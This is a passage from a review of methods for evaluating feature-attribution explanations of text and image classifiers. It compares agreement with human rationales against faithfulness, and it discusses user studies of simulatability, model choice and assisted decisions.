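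Where several answers are defensible, annotators choose differently, and most benchmarks keep only the majority's choice. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) report an agreement of 0.49 on which words HateXplain's annotators highlighted, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. When they trained BERT's attention to follow the majority's words, its F1 score for matching stretches of text was 0.539. When they trained it to follow randomly sampled words instead, the score was 0.557. On a Portuguese dataset where annotators agreed more (0.62), the score was 0.716 with the majority's words and 0.373 with random words. Each score comes from a single training run, but the results suggest that such a benchmark can distinguish good highlights from arbitrary ones only if people largely agree on what to highlight.

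Finally, the people must either know how the model works, as Lundberg and Lee's participants did, or reach answers in the same way as it does. Rationale benchmarks depend on the second condition, which has to be tested. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) cites evidence that models that answer questions about images attend to different regions from people.

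Carton and colleagues' results on text only partly support this view. Across six datasets, deleting the words people had marked lowered the predicted probability of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, by 0.3 to 0.5 on average. The model clearly used many of those words, which is the best support for treating human rationales as a guide to what a model relies on. But when Carton and colleagues gave models only the marked words, RoBERTa's predictions held up less well on five of the six datasets than those of logistic regression or a random forest, which are much simpler and generally less accurate. This may be partly because RoBERTa reacts more strongly to broken text. If it also uses context that people leave unmarked, a faithful explanation of a more accurate model could agree less with annotators than a faithful explanation of a simpler one.

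## The view that agreement with people says little about the model

Jacovi and Goldberg argued that human judgement can't be used to test an explanation's faithfulness, however careful the annotators are.

### The argument for separate tests

The argument starts from the definitions of plausibility, which depends on the reader, and faithfulness, which depends on the model. A test of one is therefore not automatically a test of the other.

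Jacovi and Goldberg argue that confusing plausibility with faithfulness is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since an implausible one would at least make the judge suspicious. Jacovi and Goldberg list Lundberg and Lee's SHAP paper among the works that conflate the two properties.

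The central premise is that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, or supply a correct one to test against, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out tests that depend on correct labels, because an explanation should account for a model's mistakes as well as its successes, and correct labels bring in people's views of what the model ought to do.

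An explanation can help users make better decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. If the model is right 80% of the time, a user who accepts every answer will be wrong 20% of the time, but one who accepts only answers with highlighted content words will never accept a wrong one. The highlighted words are still chosen at random, so they don't show which words the model used.

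This view assumes that people don't understand how the model works, which is true of large models but not of very small ones. Lundberg and Lee's participants understood the sickness score, so their answers could test a method that researchers would later use on models nobody understands. Researchers who plant a known feature in the training data also know something about the model.

The premise is also compatible with agreement with annotators being informative, since agreement is good evidence for an explanation when the model relies on the words that people mark. But a researcher needs another test to find out whether the model relies on those words, such as deleting them and watching the output. She can apply that test directly to the explanation, so the comparison with annotators adds little.

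*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* still relied on this argument in October 2026. It requires that a check be able to show that an explanation is wrong, and cites earlier work on methods whose output stays the same when researchers randomise the model's weights. Such methods explain nothing about the model, but comparing their output with human rationales wouldn't reveal this, because the agreement score would be the same before and after randomisation.

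*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) is more critical of plausibility. People explain things for several purposes, including learning, checking someone's understanding, assigning blame and persuading. The paper treats plausibility as an incentive of the explainer rather than a property of the explanation, and concludes that pursuing it in AI explanations is an ethical issue.

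### Causes of a mismatch

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, made a more practical objection to Mohseni and Ragan's benchmark. When an explanation differs from the annotators' marks, the low agreement score doesn't show whether the explanation method is poor, the model is inaccurate, or the model reasons differently from people.

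For example, an annotator marks "superb" in the review "The director of *Alien* returns with a superb film". A model might instead rely on "Alien", because most reviews in its training data that mention that film had the same label. The table shows five possible cases.

| Model relied on | Model's answer | Method highlights | Agrees with annotator | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" | positive | "superb" | yes | yes |
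| "superb" | positive | "returns" | no | no |
| "Alien" | negative | "Alien" | no | yes |
| "Alien" | positive | "Alien" | no | yes |
| "Alien" | positive | "superb" | yes | no |

Agreement with people is a reliable test of the method only when the model relied on "superb". In the bottom row, the model used a shortcut and the method failed to find it, so the explanation looks accurate and the model looks sound. This can happen when a method responds more to the text than to what the model has learned, as plain gradients did on the untrained LSTM in Atanasova and colleagues' tests.

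An explanation method can agree with people because it misreports a model that relies on shortcuts. This matters most when researchers use agreement to choose between methods. Suppose a model relies on shortcuts in 30% of texts and on the annotators' words in the rest. A perfectly faithful method would agree with annotators on 70% of texts. A method that always marked the annotators' words, whatever the model relied on, would agree on all of them, so researchers would choose it over the faithful one.

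Counting only texts that the model classified correctly excludes the case in which it answered "negative", but not the two in which it reached the right answer by relying on "Alien". Those two cases need a test of the model itself.

Measurements also show that agreement with people and faithfulness to the model can conflict. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, compared highlights of single words, pairs of words and pairs of longer phrases on fact-checking and on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Single words did best on comprehensiveness, the drop in the model's output when the highlighted text is deleted. Pairs of phrases agreed closely with annotators and did better on most other properties, but their comprehensiveness was low. Ranking highlights by agreement can therefore give a different order from ranking them by comprehensiveness.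 Comprehensiveness is only one aspect of faithfulness, so this result doesn't show that the phrases were unfaithful overall.

### Testing human rationales on models

If human rationales are to serve as the correct answers, they should do well on the tests that researchers use for explanations. Carton and colleagues checked this by treating the annotators' marks as an explanation of the model. For a text *x*, a rationale *r* and the model's predicted label $\hat y$, they computed

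$$\mathrm{Suff}(r)=1-\max\big(0,\;p(\hat y\mid x)-p(\hat y\mid r)\big),$$

$$\mathrm{Comp}(r)=\max\big(0,\;p(\hat y\mid x)-p(\hat y\mid x\setminus r)\big),$$

where $x\setminus r$ is the text without the marked words. On this scale, unlike the one in *ERASER*, high sufficiency is good.

Both numbers depend on the model's output for an empty text. One Wikipedia comment in their data ends "have a good one" and contains no personal attack, so the annotator had nothing to mark. The empty rationale still gets a sufficiency of 0.97, because the model predicts "no attack" when it sees no words at all. Carton and colleagues therefore rescaled the scores:

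$$\mathrm{Suff}^*(r)=\frac{\mathrm{Suff}(r)-\mathrm{Suff}(\varnothing)}{1-\mathrm{Suff}(\varnothing)},\qquad \mathrm{Comp}^*(r)=\frac{\mathrm{Comp}(r)}{\mathrm{Comp}(x)},$$

and cut off the results at 0 and 1. After rescaling, rationales for "no attack" are barely more informative than an empty text.

In the "not bad" example, suppose an annotator marked only "not". Keeping only that word lowers the model's output by 0.4, so sufficiency is 0.6. An empty text lowers the output by only 0.3 and scores higher, at 0.7, so the rescaled sufficiency is 0. Comprehensiveness, the drop from deleting "not", is 0.7. This is more than the 0.3 drop from deleting the whole text, so the rescaled comprehensiveness is 1. Together, the scores show that the model's output depends on "not" but that the word isn't enough to produce it alone.

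A real pair of sentences gave a similar result. In one, a man "sits" on a couch, and in the other he is "laying" on it. The annotator marked those two words, which do contradict each other. Deleting them lowered the model's probability by 0.999, but keeping only them lowered it by 0.998. Carton and colleagues' explanation is that the model had not learned that the two words conflict. The marked words are a good reason for the label, but they don't accurately show how this model reached it.

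To find out why rationales fail, Carton and colleagues deleted random words from them, from none to all in steps of 5%, and measured how quickly sufficiency and comprehensiveness fell. Comprehensiveness falls because words deleted from the rationale go back into the remaining text.

| Property of the rationale | Sufficiency falls | Comprehensiveness falls |
|---|---|---|
| Brief, with little waste | fast | fast |
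| Redundant: several words each support the label | slowly | fast |
| Padded with irrelevant words | slowly | slowly |
| Dependent: the words work only together | fast | slowly |

Rationales were mostly redundant in the three tasks with a single text (full film reviews, short review snippets and Wikipedia comments). A model can still classify a film review with half the praise removed, so a faithful explanation need not pick the annotator's words.

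In tasks that compare a text with a question or claim, the words in a rationale depended more on each other. For sentence pairs and questions about a passage, sufficiency fell fast, while comprehensiveness mostly fell slowly. A missing word can make such a rationale useless to the model, as when the annotator marked an album's release date but not its title. For fact-checking, both scores fell fast. Carton and colleagues call this a sign of irrelevant words, but by their own scheme it would mean the rationales were brief. With only six datasets, they also couldn't separate the effect of task type from that of the annotators' instructions.

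Human rationales were more useful as information about the task. On four of the six datasets, RoBERTa was more accurate when given only the words people had marked than when given the full text, in some cases after training on marked words alone. The marked words can therefore be enough for a model to find the right answer, even if a model trained on full texts also uses other words.

How much a model relies on the words annotators marked can also change during training, even when its accuracy does not. RoBERTa's accuracy levelled off after one pass through the training data, while sufficiency and comprehensiveness sometimes kept changing considerably. Carton and colleagues conclude that researchers should not simply treat human rationales as a gold standard. However, the tests may be partly at fault, because a text with most of its words deleted is unlike the text the model was trained on.

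### How people fill in what highlights leave out

Readers have to work out what the highlights in a text mean. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) reviews research arguing that people bring cognitive biases and social expectations to this task. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) uses psychological work on how people explain behaviour to identify what people expect an explanation to contain.

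Their example is a self-driving car that crashes after misreading a speed sign because of debris on its camera. A full account covers the cause of the misreading (the debris), what the car read (50 km/h instead of 20), other factors that didn't affect the reading (a bump in the road), and a contrast (with a clean camera, the car would have read the sign correctly). If an explanation omits one of these parts, people may fill it in incorrectly.

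Feature attribution shows only which part of the input mattered. For the review "Best Mexican I've ever had!", a highlight on "Mexican" doesn't show how the model interpreted the word or which change would have altered the output. One reader may think of "Best Indian I've ever had!" and conclude that the model reacts to national cuisines, while another may think of "Best fish I've ever had!" and conclude that it reacts to types of food. LIME compares the review with the text without the word, "Best I've ever had!", which may not occur to either reader. Both could find the highlight plausible and form different false beliefs from it, even if its score is accurate.

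Jacovi and colleagues did not test this conceptual analysis on readers. They also judge an explanation by whether later observations contradict the reader's understanding of the model, and regard faithfulness as useful for this but not necessary. Two of them, Jacovi and Goldberg, took a stricter position in 2020.

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, did test a theory of how people read saliency maps. They proposed that people start by expecting the model to answer as they would. People then compare the map with the one they would have drawn for each possible label, and lean towards the label whose map is more similar. In symbols, the probability that a reader assigns to label *c* after seeing map *e* for image *x* is

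$$P(c\mid e,x)\;\propto\;P(c\mid x)\,\exp\!\big[-\lambda\,(1-\mathrm{sim}(e,e_c))\big],$$

where $e_c$ is the average map that people draw for *c*, sim is cosine similarity and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the comparison counts.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 70% chance that the model called an image a toaster and a 30% chance that it called the image a quill. The map has a similarity of 0.2 to people's toaster drawings and 0.6 to their quill drawings. With $\lambda=5$, the comparison multiplies the odds of "toaster" by $e^{-2}$, or about 0.14, which lowers the probability of "toaster" from 70% to 24%.

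The experiment used 89 photographs, 59 of which an image classifier had misclassified. Participants chose which of two labels the classifier had given. Without maps, they picked the true label 73% of the time, so they did expect the classifier's labels to match their own. With maps, their accuracy rose by 14 percentage points on misclassified images and fell by about 3 points on correctly classified ones. The maps made guesses less accurate on 33 images. Across images, the theory's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.86 with people's answers. Some of that correlation comes from participants' expectations before they saw the maps, which Yang and colleagues measured directly, but the full theory predicted answers better than those expectations alone.

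In these results, agreement with people was useful for spotting a model's mistakes. A map helped readers do this when it looked like a human explanation of the wrong label and unlike one of the right label. A benchmark that compares maps only with human marks for the correct label would count such a map as a failure.

### Meaningless highlights and puzzling words

Highlights can also change how accurate people think a model is. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) showed 60 students 40 photographs of cats and dogs with labels from a simulated classifier. The classifier was right 95% of the time for some students and 70% for others. One group saw no highlights, another saw meaningful ones on features such as eyes, ears and paws, and a third saw meaningless ones on the background or a nondescript patch of fur. The researchers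 drew all the highlights by hand.

The students then looked at 50 new photographs, without labels or highlights, and guessed whether the classifier would get each one right. Those who had seen meaningless highlights expected significantly fewer correct answers than either of the other groups. Those who had seen meaningful highlights did not expect more correct answers than those who had seen none. When the students estimated the classifier's accuracy as a percentage, only the meaningless-highlights and no-highlights groups differed significantly.

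The highlights did not come from a real classifier, so their faithfulness can't have caused the effect. Nourani and colleagues note that a model can use a region that is meaningless to people. Still, the students had some reason to be cautious. If a classifier recognised dogs by the grass behind them, it would be sensible to expect mistakes on new photographs, even after seeing it get 95% of 40 right. The study had about ten students for each combination of highlights and accuracy, so it can't rule out a small benefit from meaningful highlights.

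Some features look wrong to people but are sound evidence. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, trained simple word-based classifiers on Amazon reviews. The word "problems" counted towards a positive review, because buyers write "no more problems" or "without any problems". In reviews of car products, "fit" counted towards a negative one, since people rarely mention fit unless a part doesn't fit. The classifiers reached F1 scores of at least 0.90 on new reviews, and leaving out any of the words used in the main task made them significantly worse, so these associations were not accidents of the training data.

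Qu and colleagues gave 300 people such words, chosen because they were likely to puzzle readers. Without help, people correctly guessed which sentiment a word predicted 50% of the time, no better than chance. Only 25% of their answers both got the sentiment right and accepted the word as strong evidence. A chart of how often the word appeared in positive and negative reviews improved their judgements, but people didn't find the chart alone more understandable or trustworthy than no help. Adding example reviews or typical phrases improved both their judgements and their opinion of the system, but not their confidence in their answers.

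An annotator would be unlikely to mark "problems" alone as a reason for a positive label, though she might well mark "no more problems". A faithful attribution would therefore score lower on agreement here. Part of the mismatch comes from scoring each word separately, a cause beyond Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's three. The explanation method, the model and the annotator can all be right and still disagree. People can also accept arbitrary features as reasons. Qu and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers highlighted random words in reviews and participants made up reasons why those words mattered.

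### Deciding whether to accept a prediction

Defenders of agreement can reply that most users want to know whether to accept one prediction, not to study the model. A user has some grounds to accept the answer if the highlighted words are good reasons for it, and reason to doubt it if they are irrelevant. The improvement on misclassified images in Yang and colleagues' experiment supports the second claim, although participants there guessed the classifier's label rather than deciding whether to accept it.

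The reply works if sensible highlights are more common for right answers than for wrong ones. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and its highlights look sensible for 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. After seeing sensible highlights, a user can raise her confidence in the answer from 80% to 0.72/(0.72 + 0.06) = 92%. After seeing odd ones, she should lower it to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.14) = 36%. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system is an extreme case, and it shows that the benefit doesn't require faithfulness.

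The benefit can disappear if developers choose methods for their agreement with people. If a new method also produces sensible highlights for 90% of wrong answers, the user's confidence should stay at 80% whether or not the highlights look sensible. She probably won't notice the change, because each explanation looks at least as good as before. A developer who wants to offer highlights for this purpose should measure separately how often they look sensible on right and wrong answers, because an average agreement score doesn't show the difference.

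Highlights can also help by pointing to evidence that users can check themselves. In a fact-checking study that Sun includes in the thesis, people saw a model's verdict, sometimes with a written explanation, and could open two passages of evidence. They relied mainly on the evidence to decide whether to accept the verdict, and 64% of them opened both passages for every claim. For readers who check the text this way, agreement with human rationales is a reasonable measure of a highlight's quality, because they need to find the relevant sentence whether or not the model used it.

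This defence doesn't apply to the judge in Jacovi and Goldberg's example. If a risk score depends on a defendant's postcode and the explanation lists only previous convictions, the judge could check every conviction and still not learn that the postcode affected the score.

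## The view that explanations should be judged by what people can do with them

A researcher could test the judge's understanding by having her read explanations of several risk scores and then predict how a score would change if the defendant had a different postcode. If she does no better than a judge who never saw the explanations, they haven't helped her understand the system, even if they look sensible.

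On this view, an explanation is good if it lets people predict what a model will do, choose the better of two models or find a model's faults, whether or not it looks right. The weights on "Host" and "NNTP" in the atheism example are useful partly because they look wrong, which shows readers that the classifier may fail on text without message headers.

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, argue that an explanation can be faithful, stable and easy to read without helping much in a real application. They also object to using experts' explanations as the standard. That standard may work for text and photographs, where people's reasons are intuitive and their answers usually right, but it works less well for tables with many interacting columns.

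### Tasks and their controls

Each task needs its own comparison, because people can often do well without understanding the model.

| Task | What the person does | Comparison needed |
|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | Predicts the model's output for an input | The same inputs with no highlights, or with random ones |
| Counterfactual simulation | Predicts the output for a changed input | The same predictions without explanations |
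| Model choice | Picks the model that will do better on new data | Random explanations of the same two models |
| Fault finding | Says what the model relies on, or which features to remove | People who see only inputs and outputs |
| Assisted decision | Decides a case, or whether to accept the model's answer | The person alone, the model alone, and the person with the model's output but no explanation |

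Researchers usually report simulatability as a gain:

$$\text{gain}=\text{accuracy with explanations}-\text{accuracy without them}.$$

Suppose a sentiment model classifies 80% of reviews correctly. Someone who reads each review and assumes the model agrees with her will predict about 80% of its outputs without knowing anything about it. If people who see explanations also score 80%, that is no improvement. Many studies therefore include as many examples the model got wrong as examples it got right, which lowers the score for this strategy to 50%.

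In one design, participants predict a model's outputs first without explanations and then with them. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) traces this design to Doshi-Velez and Kim and to Hase and Bansal. It compares each participant's two rounds, but participants may also improve through practice. A second group that does both rounds without explanations would show how much improvement comes from practice.

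### Guessing a classifier's output

In *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, Nguyen (2018) trained a small neural network to sort film reviews into positive and negative, and another to sort newsgroup messages by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. Paid workers saw a text with 10 or 20 highlighted words and guessed the network's answer. The instructions included examples of wrong answers, and Nguyen chose many texts that the networks had misclassified. For the reviews, 445 workers made 8,100 guesses, and for the messages, 406 workers made 7,200.

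Workers guessed correctly for 85% of reviews and 76% of messages when shown LIME's highlights, which were based on 5,000 altered copies, compared with 52% and 62% when shown random highlights. Gradients and single-word deletion did about as well as LIME, and their ranking differed between the two datasets. Reducing LIME's copies to 500 lowered its figures to 80% and 74%.

The network's mistakes were the most informative cases, because workers couldn't guess its answer just by judging the review themselves. When the network had called a positive review negative, workers who saw LIME's ten words guessed its answer 75% of the time, and workers who saw ten random words did so 35% of the time. In another test, Nguyen replaced some of the ten words chosen by gradients with random ones. The more words she replaced, the less often workers guessed correctly.

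LIME may have looked better against random highlights than it would have against no highlights. On reviews that the network had classified correctly, workers shown random highlights matched its answer only 57% of the time, although people who read a whole film review can usually tell whether it is positive. Many workers probably read only the highlighted words, and they might have done better with plain text.

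Some readers also misjudged the model when the highlights were accurate. For one message from the atheism newsgroup, the highlights included "thank", "mail", "seminary" and "proofs", all of which were more common in the Christianity newsgroup. The network confidently answered "Christianity", and deleting a few of these words changed its answer. But workers could see from the text that the message was about atheism, so they guessed that the network had answered "atheism". Nguyen suggests showing how often each word appears in each class. Charts of this kind improved people's judgements of puzzling words in Qu and colleagues' experiment.

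Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni hid the text in their version of the guessing task, so participants had to guess the class from only the three words or phrases that a method ranked highest. A confident answer scored 1 if right and −1 if wrong, an unsure answer scored 0.5 or −0.5, and no preference scored 0. The model was a convolutional network that classified either Amazon reviews or abstracts of scientific papers, and it had misclassified half the texts in each set. Across this and two other tasks, 367 people took part for reviews and 121 for abstracts.

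LIME scored highest of the nine methods, with 0.69 on reviews and 0.70 on abstracts, compared with 0.06 and 0.07 for random words. It still scored 0.64 on misclassified texts in both sets, where participants had to guess the network's wrong answer. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni explain that LIME picks words whose removal lowers the probability of the predicted class, so the words tend to be related to that class. DeepLIFT and a related method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), scored 0.21 and 0.13 on reviews when they selected single words.

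### When highlights give away the label

Highlights can reveal a model's output without showing how the model reached it, which is called leakage. Suppose that in the review "This plot drags but the acting is wonderful and moving", a method highlights "wonderful" whenever the model answers "positive" and "drags" whenever it answers "negative". A reader will guess every output correctly. But the model might be relying on the length of the review, and the highlights would not help the reader predict its answer to a new review shown without them.

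An explanation can help people predict a model's output even if the part it highlights means nothing. *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) gives the example of a bird detector whose explanations always highlight the upper half of the picture when it detects a bird and the lower half when it doesn't. Users who notice the pattern will predict the detector's output perfectly.

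LIME's highlights depend on the output too, because it usually explains the class that the model predicted and ranks words by how much they favour that class. In a mixed review, readers can infer the predicted class from whether the praise or the complaints are highlighted. The workers in Nguyen's experiment and the participants in Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's guessing task saw highlights for the same texts whose outputs they were guessing. Their scores therefore show that the highlights indicated the output, which is a weaker finding than that people had learned how the model works.

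Im and colleagues describe a control, developed by Pruthi and colleagues, in which people see explanations while they study examples but not while they are tested. Any gain must then come from something they learned about the model. The control is demanding, since a few dozen examples may be too few to learn from, and it can miss the benefit of an explanation that is useful only for the case it explains.

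Sun takes a different position in a test without human readers. A second network with the same architecture as the model learns to predict the model's outputs, and it receives highlights in both training and testing. Sun argues that this is safe because highlights, unlike written explanations, contain nothing beyond the input. The bird example contradicts this argument, because the choice of what to highlight can itself reveal the label.

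*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) notes that researchers use such automated readers because studies with people are hard to run at scale. It also warns that language models standing in for people can bypass the explanations, as a strong one might predict another model's answer by solving the problem itself. Im and colleagues cite more encouraging work by Chen and colleagues, in which people and an automated reader gave similar results and LIME helped significantly. One task in that work, however, was an artificial problem with two variables.

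Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, reduced leakage by explaining a model's answer to one question and having its answer to another predicted. They tested three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, small for 2026, on questions about Wikipedia passages. An attribution method altered the passage to find the part that mattered most to a model's answer, and a fixed template put the result into words, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". GPT-5-mini then predicted the same model's answer to a different question about the passage, with and without this explanation.

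Naming the top-ranked sentence raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 10 to 17 percentage points. Naming the top-ranked word changed it by about one point at most, and lowered it for two of the three models. Single words, which LIME normally shows for text, gave the predictor too little context. People might use them differently. A sentence could also help by pointing to the relevant part of the passage, regardless of which model produced the answer.

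Hong and Roth checked for that second possibility using the models' own step-by-step reasoning, a kind of explanation that *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests with people as well as language models. Llama 3's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24 points and predictions of the other models' answers by an average of 18 points, so most of the gain came from information about the task. The same check would work for highlights. If another model's highlights help readers just as much, the readers are not learning about the model whose answers they are predicting.

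### Choosing the better model and finding its faults

Ribeiro and colleagues wanted to know whether people could spot a classifier that would fail outside its test data. They compared two versions of the classifier for Christianity and atheism. The original got 94.0% of newsgroup test messages right but 57.3% of web pages about the same subjects. The other version, trained on data from which they had removed many misleading features by hand, got 88.6% of the messages and 69.0% of the web pages right. Anyone choosing by test accuracy would therefore have picked the version that did worse on the web pages.

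People recruited on Mechanical Turk looked at up to six messages, with up to six words from each of two classifiers' explanations side by side, and chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. There were 100 people in each of four conditions, and in all four they were good at picking the better classifier. They did better with LIME than with a simpler method that removes the most influential words one after another. Both methods worked better when the researchers chose messages whose explanations covered many different influential words than when they chose messages at random.

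No group saw the messages without explanations, so the study can't show how much of the success came from the highlights. It does show that people without training in machine learning could recognise the fault when it appeared as irrelevant words such as "posting", which occurred in 22% of the training messages. Of those messages, 99% were about atheism.

Ribeiro and colleagues then asked people to repair the worse classifier. Ten people each looked at ten explained messages and marked words that the classifier should ignore. The researchers retrained the classifier separately for each person, leaving out the words that person had marked, and showed each of the ten new classifiers to five more people. A third round produced 250 classifiers. Each round took a participant 3.6 minutes on average. Accuracy rose on the web pages, which no participant had seen. When the researchers chose messages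 for their coverage, people removed an average of 200 words, and at least half of the participants had marked 174 of them.

Everyone in the repair study worked from LIME's explanations, so the study didn't test whether people could have done as well with a plain list of common words. The repair also depended on people correctly judging which words were relevant. In Qu and colleagues' product reviews, "problems" was sound evidence of a positive review, but someone following the same instructions might well have deleted it and made the classifier worse.

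In the best-known of these studies, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It learned to predict "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight of the predictions were correct, and the other two misclassified a husky in snow and a wolf without snow.

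| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The highlights covered the snow, so the students could see what the classifier was using. But the students looked at the same ten pictures twice, and some might have noticed the snow on a second look anyway. No group looked twice without highlights, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The change from 12 to 25 is still large, and reliance on snow is easy to see in a heatmap.

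Results were worse when the faults were less obvious. In another of Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's tasks, people compared highlights from a well-trained network and a worse one and chose the more reasonable. For reviews, the worse network was trained for one pass through the data instead of eight, and its F1 score was 0.81, against 0.90 for the other. No method did significantly better than random highlights, and LIME scored −0.02 on the scale from −1 to 1. Participants also barely agreed with one another.

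For abstracts, the worse network had learned from a narrow range of topics. LRP with phrases scored highest at 0.12, while LIME scored 0.03. The LRP score rose to 0.24 when both networks had classified the abstract correctly. When two explanations were about equally sensible, people tended to prefer the one that listed more pieces of text. Some also marked down phrases that ran from one sentence into the next. These preferences affect a method's score but have nothing to do with which network is better.

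Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, gave 796 people on Mechanical Turk a similar choice between models that predict the price of Airbnb listings. One model was trained on listings from New York and the other on listings from Los Angeles, and both would be used in New York. The Los Angeles models scored better on their own validation data but worse on the New York test set. Each person made ten choices by comparing pairs of bar charts of feature importance. The charts came from SHAP, from a linear model (ridge or lasso) or, as a placebo, from random numbers.

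People chose correctly 61.6% of the time with SHAP and 54.8% with the placebo. Most of SHAP's advantage came from one version of the data, which had eight extra columns. On that version, people chose correctly 69.5% of the time with SHAP and 60.2% with the placebo, so SHAP added about nine points, though it would seem to add 19.5 if compared with a coin toss. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people with uninformative charts picked the model with the smaller displayed error, which was the right choice in six of the ten comparisons.

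In the version without the extra columns, ridge regression did best at 55.1%, compared with 52.6% for SHAP and 49.5% for the placebo. With the extra columns, ridge regression fell to 46.7%, well below the placebo. These raw percentages don't adjust for the large differences in difficulty between pairs. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that an explanation is always better than none, even when it is an exact account of a simple model.

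Im and colleagues recruited people with machine-learning experience. Participants chose between a model that detected trains and buses and one that had learned from mislabelled pictures and detected cars, vans and trucks instead. After 32 examples, they answered 15 questions about which detector would do better. Some saw saliency maps only with the examples, and others saw them with the test pictures too. The maps came from Grad-CAM, from SmoothGrad (a gradient method) or from an artificial "oracle", which used nearly the same pattern of highlights for every picture with the same correct answer.

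Without maps, people were right 67.8% of the time. Their accuracy was 80.0% when SmoothGrad maps appeared only with the examples and 48.9% when they also appeared with the test pictures. Even the oracle, designed to leak the answer, reached only 75.6%. None of the differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Maps also didn't significantly improve people's predictions of whether blurring part of a picture would change a detector's answer. The percentages are consistent with about six people per condition, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

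Im and colleagues also conclude that explanations helped people describe the models, but only part of their data supports this. Among people choosing between detectors, 41.7% of those with the oracle mentioned the mistakes on cars and other vehicles, compared with 16.7% of those with no maps and 12.5% of those with real ones. In the blurring task, blurring never changed a negative answer. Five in six people without maps noticed this, compared with a third of those with the oracle and one in eight of those with real maps. One person with Grad-CAM wrote instead that the detector "looks for streaks of similar colour that form a pattern". The highlights may have distracted people from a simple rule visible in the outputs.

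### Deciding with a model's help

When users have a case to decide, an explanation can do harm by persuading them to accept a wrong answer.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni tested this on predictions that the network was unsure about. People saw the predicted class, the probabilities and the top three pieces of evidence for and against the prediction, but not the text, and guessed the true class. With LIME, they scored 0.50 on reviews that the network had classified correctly and −0.45 on those it had misclassified, for an average of 0.02. With random words as evidence, the average was 0.05. People mostly followed the network, and LIME did not help them correct it, even though it had been the best method for conveying the network's answer.

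Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, ran a larger study with photographs. They asked 320 people to accept or reject the label that a classifier had given to an ImageNet image or to a photograph of one of 120 dog breeds. Everyone saw the label and the classifier's confidence. Some also saw a heatmap made by Grad-CAM, by Extremal Perturbation (which searches for the small set of pixels that most raises the class score), or by a separate program that finds the most prominent object without using the classifier. Others saw the three most similar training images with the same label. A third of the images had small alterations designed to fool the classifier.

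| Shown with label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people using the three kinds of heatmap did not differ significantly in accuracy. A map of the prominent object contains no information about what the classifier used, so Grad-CAM's users gained little or nothing from the information about the classifier in their map. People shown similar training images were significantly more accurate than people shown Grad-CAM maps. In a follow-up with 11 machine-learning researchers, average accuracy was 76.7% with similar images and 68.0% with Grad-CAM.

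The ImageNet results are better when Nguyen and colleagues count only unaltered images and weight them by how often each kind occurs. The classifier alone, accepting its own labels above a fixed confidence, was then right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only its label and confidence were right 84.8% of the time, and people with heatmaps were right about 87% to 89% of the time. So about half of the best result's improvement over the classifier came from the person and the confidence score, without any explanation.

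On unaltered dog photographs, people with heatmaps did worse than the classifier alone, which was right 81.1% of the time. People who saw only the classifier's confidence score also did worse, so heatmaps can't be the whole cause. Most participants couldn't tell similar breeds apart, and a heatmap that covers the dog's body doesn't help with that. Across all the dog images, people did significantly worse with Extremal Perturbation than with the confidence score alone, while the small drop with Grad-CAM could be due to chance. On the altered dog images, showing people either heatmaps or similar images tended to make them accept wrong labels.

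Jesus and colleagues ran their test with three professional fraud analysts, using an online shop's payment records and the model the shop already used. The analysts reviewed only payments the model was uncertain about, and half of these were fraudulent. They worked first from the transaction data alone, then with the model's risk score added, and finally with an explanation that listed the six most important of 111 columns. TreeInterpreter, the third explainer, is made for models built from decision trees.

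| What analysts saw | Decisions | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 44.6 s |
| With LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 50.3 s |
| With SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 45.7 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 43.0 s |

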